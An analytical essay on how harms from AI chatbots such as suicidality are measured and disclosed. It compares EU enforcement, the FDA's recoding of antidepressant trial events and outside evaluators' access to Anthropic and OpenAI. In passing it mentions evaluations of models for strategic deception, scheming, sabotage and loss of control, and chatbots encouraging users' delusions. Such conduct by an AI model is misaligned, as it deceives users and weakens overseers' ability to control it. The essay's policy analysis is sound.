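In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. The breaches included failing to give researchers access to public data and keeping an advertising archive that lacked essential information. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, is trying to overturn the fine and that the US government has said it will support him in court.

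In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had broken the rules. DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025) reports that the Commission said the companies may have made it hard for researchers to get public data, which could affect research into whether children see harmful content. The law firm Slaughter and May describes both companies' objections in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied any breach and said it had already changed its data access tools to comply. TikTok argued that loosening its safeguards could conflict with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, and asked regulators to explain how to follow both laws.

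TikTok's concern is reasonable because even public posts can reveal a person's health or politics. But it is a weaker reason to withhold totals or a detector's error rates, which can be published without identifying anyone. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026).

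Meta settled another part of its case in November 2026 with binding promises to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers' access to data. The Commission doesn't appear to have made a final decision on that issue for either Meta or TikTok.

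### What the Act requires of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Its search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Act has no separate category for chatbots, but the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web to answer questions.

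OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, the Commission said in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce risks, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, pay for yearly audits, and give researchers access to data. It will also have to publish moderation reports twice a year and keep a public archive of the advertisements in ChatGPT.

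It is unclear how far these duties cover ordinary conversations that don't involve a web search. This matters because someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan or a delusion may never trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the Commission doesn't seem to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision, although it designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messaging. They suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess.

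Even on the broader reading, the Act doesn't list harm rates that a chatbot company must publish. The report template is designed for platforms that remove posts. If ChatGPT encourages someone's delusion and nobody intervenes, there is no moderation decision to count. The Transparency Database covers online platforms, so OpenAI may not have to contribute to it for a service the Commission treats as a search engine.

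The risk assessment is more likely to cover these harms. Scott and Jahangir report that Google already assesses the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. OpenAI could do the same without estimating how common either problem is. If it did give a rate, an auditor could check it against OpenAI's records but might still accept OpenAI's definition of a case.

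Researchers who passed the vetting could ask for the missing evidence, such as the error rates behind OpenAI's estimate of how many users are suicidal. The route for public data will probably be less useful to them than it is on a social network, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. If they asked to read those conversations, OpenAI could make the same privacy objection as TikTok, with a much stronger case.

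## Antidepressant trials whose suicidal events were recoded

When drug companies tested antidepressants on under-18s, they had similar control over the figures on suicidal events. They ran the trials, chose the terms for adverse events and reported the counts. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence after someone takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had outside experts reclassify the possible suicidal events, and their classifications show how far the companies' labels had been wrong, and in which direction.

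### Study 329

The best-known of these trials is Study 329. Between 1994 and 1998, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) on depressed 12- to 18-year-olds. For eight weeks, 93 took paroxetine, 95 took the older antidepressant imipramine, and 87 took a placebo. A 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

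Doctors in the trial described adverse events in their own words, and the company translated these into standard terms from its own dictionary. For most suicidal thoughts and acts, it used "emotional lability", which normally means rapid changes of mood. In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) used the trial's records to count the patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour again.

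| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's full report on the trial | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Independent reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The reanalysis more than doubled the paroxetine count, but the rate on paroxetine rose only from 4.7 times the placebo rate in the 2001 article to 5.1 times. So the article already contained a warning sign, but a doctor who read about a few cases of emotional lability had little reason to think of suicide.

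The extra cases made chance a less likely explanation for the gap. If paroxetine had no effect on suicidal behaviour, a gap as large as five patients to one would turn up in about one trial in five, and a gap as large as eleven to two in about one in fifty. Le Noury and colleagues did not run such tests on the harms data because they knew of no valid way to interpret the results.

Part of the increase arose because Le Noury and colleagues included the weeks when patients were coming off their drugs, which the company had mostly assigned to a later phase of the trial. They acknowledged that other reviewers might classify some patients differently, and identified three whose cases were especially debatable.

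The 2001 article also obscured psychiatric harm by grouping it with headaches and dizziness as "nervous system" events. Patients on paroxetine had 115 such events and patients on placebo had 65, so the rate per patient was about 1.7 times as high on paroxetine. Without the headaches and dizziness, the counts were 61 and 15, and the rate was 3.8 times as high. The article also left out any type of event that affected fewer than 5% of patients, which can hide rare harms even when they are serious.

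Le Noury and colleagues read the original forms for 93 patients and found that the company's lists omitted 14% of the adverse events on paroxetine and 13% of those on placebo. The omissions look more like carelessness than concealment, since the rates were almost equal in the two groups.

The reanalysis also has weaknesses. The forms ran to about 77,000 pages, and GSK let the team see them only through a remote desktop so slow that one person had to do most of the reading. The team therefore concentrated on patients who had dropped out or were already known to have become suicidal, and may have missed events among the rest. Some of its members had joined because they doubted the original conclusions. To limit bias, they assigned the new codes without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and made their data available to others.

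It is harder to say whether GSK chose the term "emotional lability" to hide suicidal behaviour. Its *Appendix VII* describes a patient in another paroxetine trial whose doctor reported a "suicidal gesture" in April 1993, a year before Study 329 began. GSK also coded that event as emotional lability. This suggests that the company generally coded such events this way, rather than adopting the term to disguise the results of one disappointing trial, but the practice still favoured the company. GSK told the team that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors".

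New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it had unlawfully promoted Paxil for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*. The settlement also covered an allegation that GSK had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article. The journal that published the article didn't add an expression of concern until 30 September 2025, Gizmodo reported. In 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought to force the publisher to retract it.

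### How the FDA had the events reclassified

The FDA noticed GSK's odd coding of adverse events long before the independent reanalysis. Mosholder (2002), in *Clinical Review*, assessed the company's paediatric trials for the agency and found that the most prominent adverse reactions seemed to be behavioural, and that GSK had coded them as "hostility", "emotional lability" and similar terms. He called this coding "potentially confusing" and said more information would help.

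GSK then searched its paediatric trials for suicidal events, and in July 2003 the FDA asked the makers of other antidepressants to do the same. Mosholder analysed the results. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that across 22 trials with 4,250 patients, he found that those on antidepressants were nearly twice as likely to become suicidal as those on placebo. FDA officials cancelled his testimony at a public hearing in February 2004 to allow further analysis. The cancellation led to congressional investigations.

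FDA officials had reason to distrust the data because the companies had used such different labels. In one trial, a girl who slapped herself in the face was counted as having attempted suicide. Errors like this could exaggerate a drug's danger, and labels like "emotional lability" could hide it. The FDA therefore commissioned researchers at Columbia University to classify the events from 25 trials, which included 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17. Drug companies had sponsored 24 of the trials.

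The companies first searched their databases for text such as "suic", "overdos", "hang" and "cut". They could discard obvious false matches, such as "gas" in "gastrointestinal". This search produced 114 possibly suicidal events. A text search can miss a suicidal act that a doctor described in other words, so the researchers expanded the review to include all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events, which brought the total to 427.

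For each event, the company wrote a short narrative from the trial forms and other sources, such as hospital records. The FDA removed the names of the drug and the company, and anything that showed whether the patient was taking a placebo. The Columbia researchers then removed the labels that the company and the trial doctor had given the event.

Nine outside experts on suicide classified the narratives under a new scheme with eight categories, the Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA). An event counts as a suicide attempt only if it involves self-injury and at least some intention to die. Cutting oneself only to relieve distress and thinking about suicide without acting fall into other categories. If a patient's intention was unclear or the patient denied it, the experts could infer it from the circumstances, such as the number of pills taken.

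Three experts read each event independently. When they disagreed, they reviewed the event again, then discussed it, and had to classify it as indeterminate if they still couldn't agree. All three initially gave the same answer for 366 of the 427 events, or 86%. Any two of them therefore agreed about 90% of the time, compared with 71% to 77% for the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI. But the tasks were different, and many of the 427 events were probably accidents that were easy to classify.

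The FDA also tested whether people who weren't suicide experts could apply the scheme. Four of its reviewers, including two paediatricians and a pharmacist, classified 15% of the events, with extra difficult cases. They matched the experts 89% of the time. Their kappa was 0.84, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Errors in both directions

The experts disagreed with the companies about whether 38 events were possibly suicidal. They added 26 that the companies had labelled as something else and removed 12, so the total rose from 114 to 128. One added event involved an 11-year-old boy who had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself. The company had labelled this "exacerbation of major depressive disorder", and the researchers found the case only because he had gone to hospital.

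For suicide attempts, the correction instead lowered the count from 78 to 34, counting one event per patient. The experts rejected 45 of the attempts the companies had recorded and added one.

| Category | Companies' count | Experts' count | Companies' sensitivity | Companies' precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly suicidal events | 114 | 128 | 80% | 89% |
| Suicide attempts | 78 | 34 | 97% | 42% |

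The last two columns treat the experts' classifications as correct. On that basis, the companies missed a fifth of the possibly suicidal events, and more than half of the suicide attempts they reported were something less serious. The true share they missed could be higher, because the experts saw only injuries, overdoses, serious events and events found by the word search.

The companies probably over-counted suicide attempts because the FDA had asked them to identify attempts without defining the term, and they tended to apply it to any self-injury or suicidal thought. Whether a company over-counts or under-counts can apparently also change with its audience. By then regulators were watching closely, so leaving out a real attempt might have caused a company more trouble than counting a slap as one.

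The FDA's final analysis used the experts' labels and covered 24 trials with 4,582 patients. The odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 2.22 times as high on an antidepressant as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 3.60), according to Leon (2008). About 4% of patients on an antidepressant and 2% of those on placebo had a suicidal event, according to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*. Nobody in these trials died by suicide.

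Among depressed patients, the new labels produced a lower estimate of the risk than the companies' labels had, but a narrower margin of error made the remaining risk more believable. The FDA (2006) later called the analysis the "first systematic demonstration of a causal link" between antidepressants and suicidality.

The Columbia experts could not correct everything, because the companies had still written the narratives. *Duty to Warn* (2020) doubts that the process solved the problem of mislabelled events, and gives Study 329 as an example. The experts may never have seen an event if the trial doctor didn't ask about suicidal thoughts, or if nobody copied the event from the patient's form into the company's database.

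Most of the trials also relied on patients or their families to mention suicidal thoughts without being asked. *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* cites a study in which this method found only 40% as many suicidal events as systematic questioning. The paper also suggests that patients on medication might be more likely to mention suicidal thoughts, perhaps because side effects give them more to discuss. If 8% of each group had suicidal thoughts, and half of those on the drug but only a quarter of those on placebo mentioned them, the trial would record rates of 4% and 2%. That is the difference the FDA found, and it would appear even though the drug had no effect on suicidal thoughts.

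This objection has some weight, especially since one trial that did ask systematically found no difference between two antidepressants and placebo. But it probably doesn't explain the whole result, because serious events are harder to overlook, and they were also almost twice as common on antidepressants. In Mosholder's earlier analysis, 54 of 2,298 patients on antidepressants had a suicide-related event that the companies classed as serious, compared with 24 of 1,952 on placebo.

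In 2010 the FDA recommended that all psychiatric trials use a questionnaire that matches the Columbia categories, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments in children*. Trial staff now ask every patient the same simple questions, so the count depends less on who speaks up unprompted.

### The warning and its effects

In October 2004 the FDA ordered antidepressant makers to add a boxed warning, its strongest kind, alerting doctors to the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. In 2006 the agency's advisers reviewed 372 adult trials with almost 100,000 patients. Leon reports that they voted six to two for a warning, provided it also mentioned the danger of leaving depression untreated. The FDA extended the boxed warning to young adults in May 2007.

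Researchers still disagree about whether the warning did more harm than good. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, estimated that antidepressant use among American adolescents was down by almost a third in the second year after the warnings. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were up by about a fifth. They found no change in deaths by suicide.

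The evidence that the warning led to deaths, by frightening families away from a treatment that worked, is weaker than the evidence for the risk itself. A count of poisonings includes accidents and leaves out every other method of suicide, and many other things changed in teenagers' lives over the same years. *Duty to Warn* argues that the evidence justifies the warning.

Comparing teenagers who take antidepressants with those who don't wouldn't establish whether the drugs cause suicide attempts either. *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* describes a study of one large healthcare system where a suicide attempt was a common reason for starting the drugs. A careless analyst could blame a drug for attempts that had led doctors to prescribe it.

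### Who codes and reports adverse events now

Drug companies and regulators now both use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). A coder matches the doctor's words to a specific term, which belongs to broader groups such as psychiatric or cardiovascular disorders. MedDRA has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts, so a company would find it much harder today to justify coding either as "emotional lability".

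Coders still have to use judgement when they apply the MedDRA dictionary, and in a company's own trials they usually work for the company or its contractors. Independent coders also make debatable choices. Le Noury and colleagues classed dizziness in Study 329 as a cardiovascular event, although they could also have classed it as neurological under MedDRA. This helped raise the number of cardiovascular events on paroxetine from 7 in the company's report to 44 in theirs.

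US law also sets deadlines. During a trial, a company has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected event if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, or seven days if the event was also fatal or life-threatening. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious and unexpected events within 15 days, even if it doubts that the drug was responsible or has no solution to announce.

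Regulators search these reports for warning signs themselves. One common method compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug and in reports about others. If 60 of a drug's 2,000 reports (3%) mention suicidal thoughts, compared with 1% for all other drugs, the ratio is three and someone should investigate. But a lawsuit or a news story can prompt more people to report a side effect, so the ratio doesn't show that the drug triples the risk. The FDA can also check a suspicion against insurance and medical records through its Sentinel network.

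*Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that doctors and patients left a median of 94% of side effects unreported. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, so the true number of side effects could be anywhere from about six to 50 times the number reported. That range is too wide for anyone to correct a count of reports with confidence.

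Such a count also has no reliable denominator. By December 2001, GSK's database contained 926 reports about paroxetine patients under 17, but GSK could not tell from them how many others had taken the drug without trouble.

Despite these rules, manufacturers still do much of the work. They design and pay for most trials of new drugs, train the doctors who record adverse events, code those events and write the narratives. They also receive many of the reports about drugs on sale, and decide whether each one is serious and unexpected enough to fall under the 15-day deadline.

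*Duty to Warn* cites a comparison of 142 psychiatric drug trials, which found that journal articles omitted 53% of the suicides and 62% of all the deaths that companies had disclosed in online registries. Comparing the articles with the registries revealed these omissions, much as comparing the EU's two accounts of the same moderation decisions revealed mismatches.

A drug regulator can demand the underlying records and have someone else classify them, which is the biggest difference from the situation with AI companies. The FDA did not have to accept the drug companies' definition of a suicide attempt or wait for them to publish their error rates.

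### Limits of the comparison with chatbots

In the antidepressant trials, 4% of patients on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo had suicidal events, so the FDA could attribute only about half of the 4% to the drugs. Published chatbot rates usually have no control group, and without one, nobody can tell how much of OpenAI's figure for suicidal users to attribute to its chatbot.

A control group also protects a comparison from some labelling errors. If a coder misses half of the suicidal events in both groups, rates of 4% on the drug and 2% on placebo become 2% and 1%, and the risk still appears to double. A chatbot company's published rate has no control group, so missing half of the cases would halve the rate.

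In a trial, researchers also know who took the drug, how much they took and for how long. Some people send a chatbot one message a week while others talk to it for hours a day, and the company may change the model while they are using it. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, just as some teenagers start antidepressants after a suicide attempt. A higher rate of suicidality among heavy users therefore wouldn't by itself show that the chatbot harmed them.

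In some respects, AI companies have better data than the FDA had. Antidepressant trials usually exclude people who have recently attempted suicide, so their results may not apply to the patients at greatest risk. The Columbia experts had to judge a child's intentions from a drug company's summary of a doctor's notes, whereas an AI company often has every word of the conversation.

Researchers could create the missing control group by giving some volunteers access to a chatbot and others none, then asking everyone the same questions about suicidal thoughts. If 0.15% of people without a chatbot had explicit suicidal intent in a given week and access doubled that rate, a trial would need about 16,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would have about seven times as many people as all 24 trials that led to the FDA's warning combined.

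## Who is let into AI companies, and on what terms

When the FDA wanted to know how many young people in antidepressant trials had become suicidal, it could get drug companies to describe each event in writing. Outsiders who want to study an AI company's records usually need its permission. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few evaluation groups more access than before, on terms the companies helped write. New laws also require AI companies to report some harms.

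### METR's team at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

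METR largely decides how to investigate. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and findings and decide what to publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it accepts a lot of free use of the companies' models, which it also needs for its own research.

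Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can make METR remove information in certain categories. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic decides what falls into each category. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

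METR's first big report after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much a company can remove. For the report, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on subjects such as computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025.

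For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had described in October. METR had started the work in August, which may explain the difference. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

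A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Readers are still better off than with only Anthropic's word, because METR saw the evidence and was free to disagree. But nobody else can redo the analysis, and the result depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate.

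### Accenture and OpenAI's four assessors

Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. The Next Web reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture, and that Anthropic had admitted evaluation should not work this way.

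Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by firms that are new to evaluating its models. If this applies to Accenture, which Anthropic pays, Anthropic will have more control over it than over METR, which it doesn't pay.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes its agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests whether models deceive people) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). Each group agrees on the scope of its work with OpenAI, so the company has some say over the questions. The groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Delays matter because companies update their chatbots so often that a late report may describe a model that few people still use.

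Stan, summarising a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the talks, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict limits on publication until at least 5 October. Weeks earlier, both had promised evaluators the freedom to publish their main findings. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and the ideas under discussion included having staff watch evaluators and banning them from working at two companies at once. Such a ban would make companies harder to compare, because no evaluator could apply the same method inside both. OpenAI told Reuters that it didn't want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

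### What the evaluators are not counting

None of these arrangements appears to cover how often users come to harm. METR's November report was about the speed of research. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage as the subjects it assessed for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had earlier arranged outside tests of GPT-5 on similar subjects, as well as on hacking and planning biology experiments. Evaluators can study most of these without reading any user's conversations.

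Transluce probably has the most relevant experience, from its tests with simulated suicidal users. If OpenAI let Transluce apply the definitions from those tests to a random sample of real conversations, the resulting harm rate wouldn't depend on OpenAI's taxonomy or detector.

A count like this would need more people than METR had at Anthropic, or a more efficient way of sampling. Suppose 0.15% of conversations contain explicit suicidal intent. To estimate that rate to within about a fifth, evaluators would need a random sample of about 64,000 conversations, which would contain about 96 real cases. Reading them all at one minute each would take about 1,070 hours. METR's two and a half people had about 1,100 hours in eleven weeks, so estimating this one rate would have taken almost all their time. Evaluators could reduce the work by over-sampling conversations that are likely to be cases,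 as Pinterest does with posts.

Harm in conversations is nevertheless easier to measure than the risks these evaluators study. Cotra, who works for METR but was giving a personal view, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. By contrast, the methods for estimating how common a condition is in a population are decades old. Companies and evaluators put loss of control first because they think it could be catastrophic, but as a result outsiders have the best access to study the risks for which their findings are hardest to check.

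If METR ever produced a harm rate, Anthropic could also use its redaction rights to remove it. The number of suicidal conversations is not customer data in the same way as someone's messages, but Anthropic decides what counts as customer data. A promise never to include totals would remove the doubt.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Critics worry that evaluators who depend on a company for access will go easy on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were bound by the rules that govern accountants.

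METR itself has provided some of the best evidence for this concern. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that it relies on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. It objected to relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

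Any careful author might drop a weak claim that hardly matters, but an evaluator that drops only the unflattering ones will make the company look slightly better than it is. METR stands by its conclusions, and it has published nothing that shows how it treated weak claims in the companies' favour.

The companies could also leave METR's project without the public finding out. METR named four participants, but outsiders can't tell whether any others joined and withdrew. Suppose ten companies join a project like this and the evaluators find serious problems at three of them. If those three leave, the report will cover seven companies with no serious problems, and readers won't know that three left. They can't treat a company's absence as bad news, because it may never have joined. The same doubt stopped unravelling in Dye's model.

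METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

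Both times, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted that the risk was low. This could reflect either an honest judgement or timidity. METR's disclosure of the survey mistake is stronger evidence of independence, because it could easily have left out such an embarrassing detail. METR's relationships with companies seem more likely to affect what it leaves out than to make it state something false.

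The fear of losing access is realistic, since companies can refuse to be tested. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute.

Evaluators can resist this pressure better if they agree on common terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. If every respected evaluator insisted on such conditions, a company couldn't choose the most obliging one. But it could still refuse to let anyone in unless a government required access. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

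### California's count of crisis referrals

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, comes close to requiring companies to publish a harm rate. It covers chatbots that can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those used only for tasks such as customer service. From July 2027, companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

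The law also requires companies to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. But it doesn't specify the methods or require companies to report what they find. The only number they have to report is the number of referrals. Each company decides what triggers a referral, builds the system that makes referrals and counts them.

A high count of referrals could mean that a chatbot has many users in distress, or that it is good at detecting them. Suppose users of two chatbots each disclose suicidal thoughts 10,000 times in a year. The first chatbot makes referrals for 9,000 of these disclosures and another 3,000 unnecessary referrals, so its company reports 12,000. The second makes referrals for only 2,000 disclosures and no unnecessary ones, so its company reports 2,000. The second chatbot misses eight times as many disclosures (8,000 compared with 1,000), but its lower count could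 easily lead a reader to conclude that it is safer.

In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT named a hotline almost a third less often after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The same change among real users would reduce the number of hotline referrals, even if just as many teenagers were in crisis.

An earlier version of the bill would have made companies report how often their chatbots brought up suicide with users. That would have measured the product's behaviour more directly, but legislators removed the requirement. The final law lets people sue if a violation injures them, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Lawsuits may therefore reveal more about how these systems fail than the annual reports do.

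### Laws on reporting serious incidents

Other laws require companies to report individual incidents to the authorities. Legislators define what counts as an incident, but the company usually has to notice an event and decide whether it fits the definition.

| Law | What the company must report | Who defines the harm | Who finds the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, yearly | The state chose what to count, but the company decides when to refer someone | The company |
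| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | The state | Mainly the company, although the public can also report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | The state | The company |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The EU | The company |

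SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both are mainly about catastrophes. SB 53 covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death. It also covers harm from "catastrophic risks", meaning the risks of certain kinds of incident, such as biological weapons attacks, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

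A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot wouldn't normally fit SB 53's definition. Even a hundred such deaths probably wouldn't, because the threshold of 50 people applies to a single incident. The law could therefore work as intended and still produce no information about the harms that OpenAI estimated in October 2025.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, so a single suicide could count. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models gives companies that sign it 10 days to make a first report of a death.

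A company can report only the deaths it learns about, and it may never find out why someone stopped using its chatbot. It also has to judge whether the chatbot contributed to a death. The FDA's rule for drugs already on sale gives manufacturers less discretion in judging whether their product contributed.

Regulators can also demand information directly. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Regulators can use an order like this to find out whether a company has looked for a harm, which they can't learn from a report of individual incidents.

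### How much companies disclose without being forced to

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The 2025 edition added indicators on usage data and on monitoring models after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, and large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored in the middle. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

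The lower average doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers changed the indicators and scored some companies for the first time. The finding about usage is more useful here, since it suggests that the lack of reliable harm rates is one example of how little companies disclose about what happens after they release their models.

The index also rewards disclosure whether or not the disclosed figures are accurate. A company could publish a harm rate three times too high or too low and still count as more transparent than one that publishes nothing.

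### Borrowing from drug safety

Some researchers want a reporting system for AI like the one for drug side effects. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Gailmard, Spence and Ho, 2025) argues that such a system would let governments learn about risks that emerge in real use, and that it could start small, without a new agency or much new spending. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who investigate them in good faith, and a central body to pass reports on to every company whose systems might have the same flaw.

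These systems would give users, doctors and researchers a way to report a harm that isn't in any company's taxonomy. Someone whose relative became deluded while using a chatbot in early 2025 could have reported it before OpenAI was looking for such cases. But reports alone can't show how often a harm occurs, because many cases would probably go unreported, as many drug side effects do.

An outside evaluator with access to a random sample of conversations could provide the missing rate. Reports could reveal a new kind of harm, and the evaluator could then estimate how common it is.

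### The companies' objections

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. This is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a much weaker one for withholding harm rates. Knowing that 0.15% of a rival's users show suicidal intent wouldn't help anyone build a better model. The figure isn't a trade secret just because it might help a rival's advertising or a plaintiff's lawyer.

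Security is a more serious concern, since every group with access is another target for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, it found intruders probing its systems. Their probes included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left open by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

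METR tries to limit the damage from a leak by restricting what each employee knows. It has six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with (METR, 2026). Evaluators who use a company's own equipment also have less need to take away copies of confidential material. These precautions were designed mainly to protect secrets about models, and people's conversations about suicide would need at least as much care.

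Cost is unlikely to be a good reason for the largest companies to refuse. At $100 an hour, the 1,070 hours of reading in the earlier example would cost about $107,000. Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, almost 1,900 times that amount. Clinicians would charge more, and preparing the data securely could cost much more than reading it. A small chatbot company might struggle to pay for this, so a law could exempt companies with few users or let them share an evaluator.

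Privacy is the strongest objection to letting outsiders measure harm in conversations. People who tell a chatbot about abuse or suicidal thoughts may never have told anyone else, and many would object to a stranger reading their words. But OpenAI's reviewers already read some conversations, so these aren't entirely private even without outside evaluators. Evaluators also may not need to read many conversations if they can run their own detector on the company's computers and take away only the totals.

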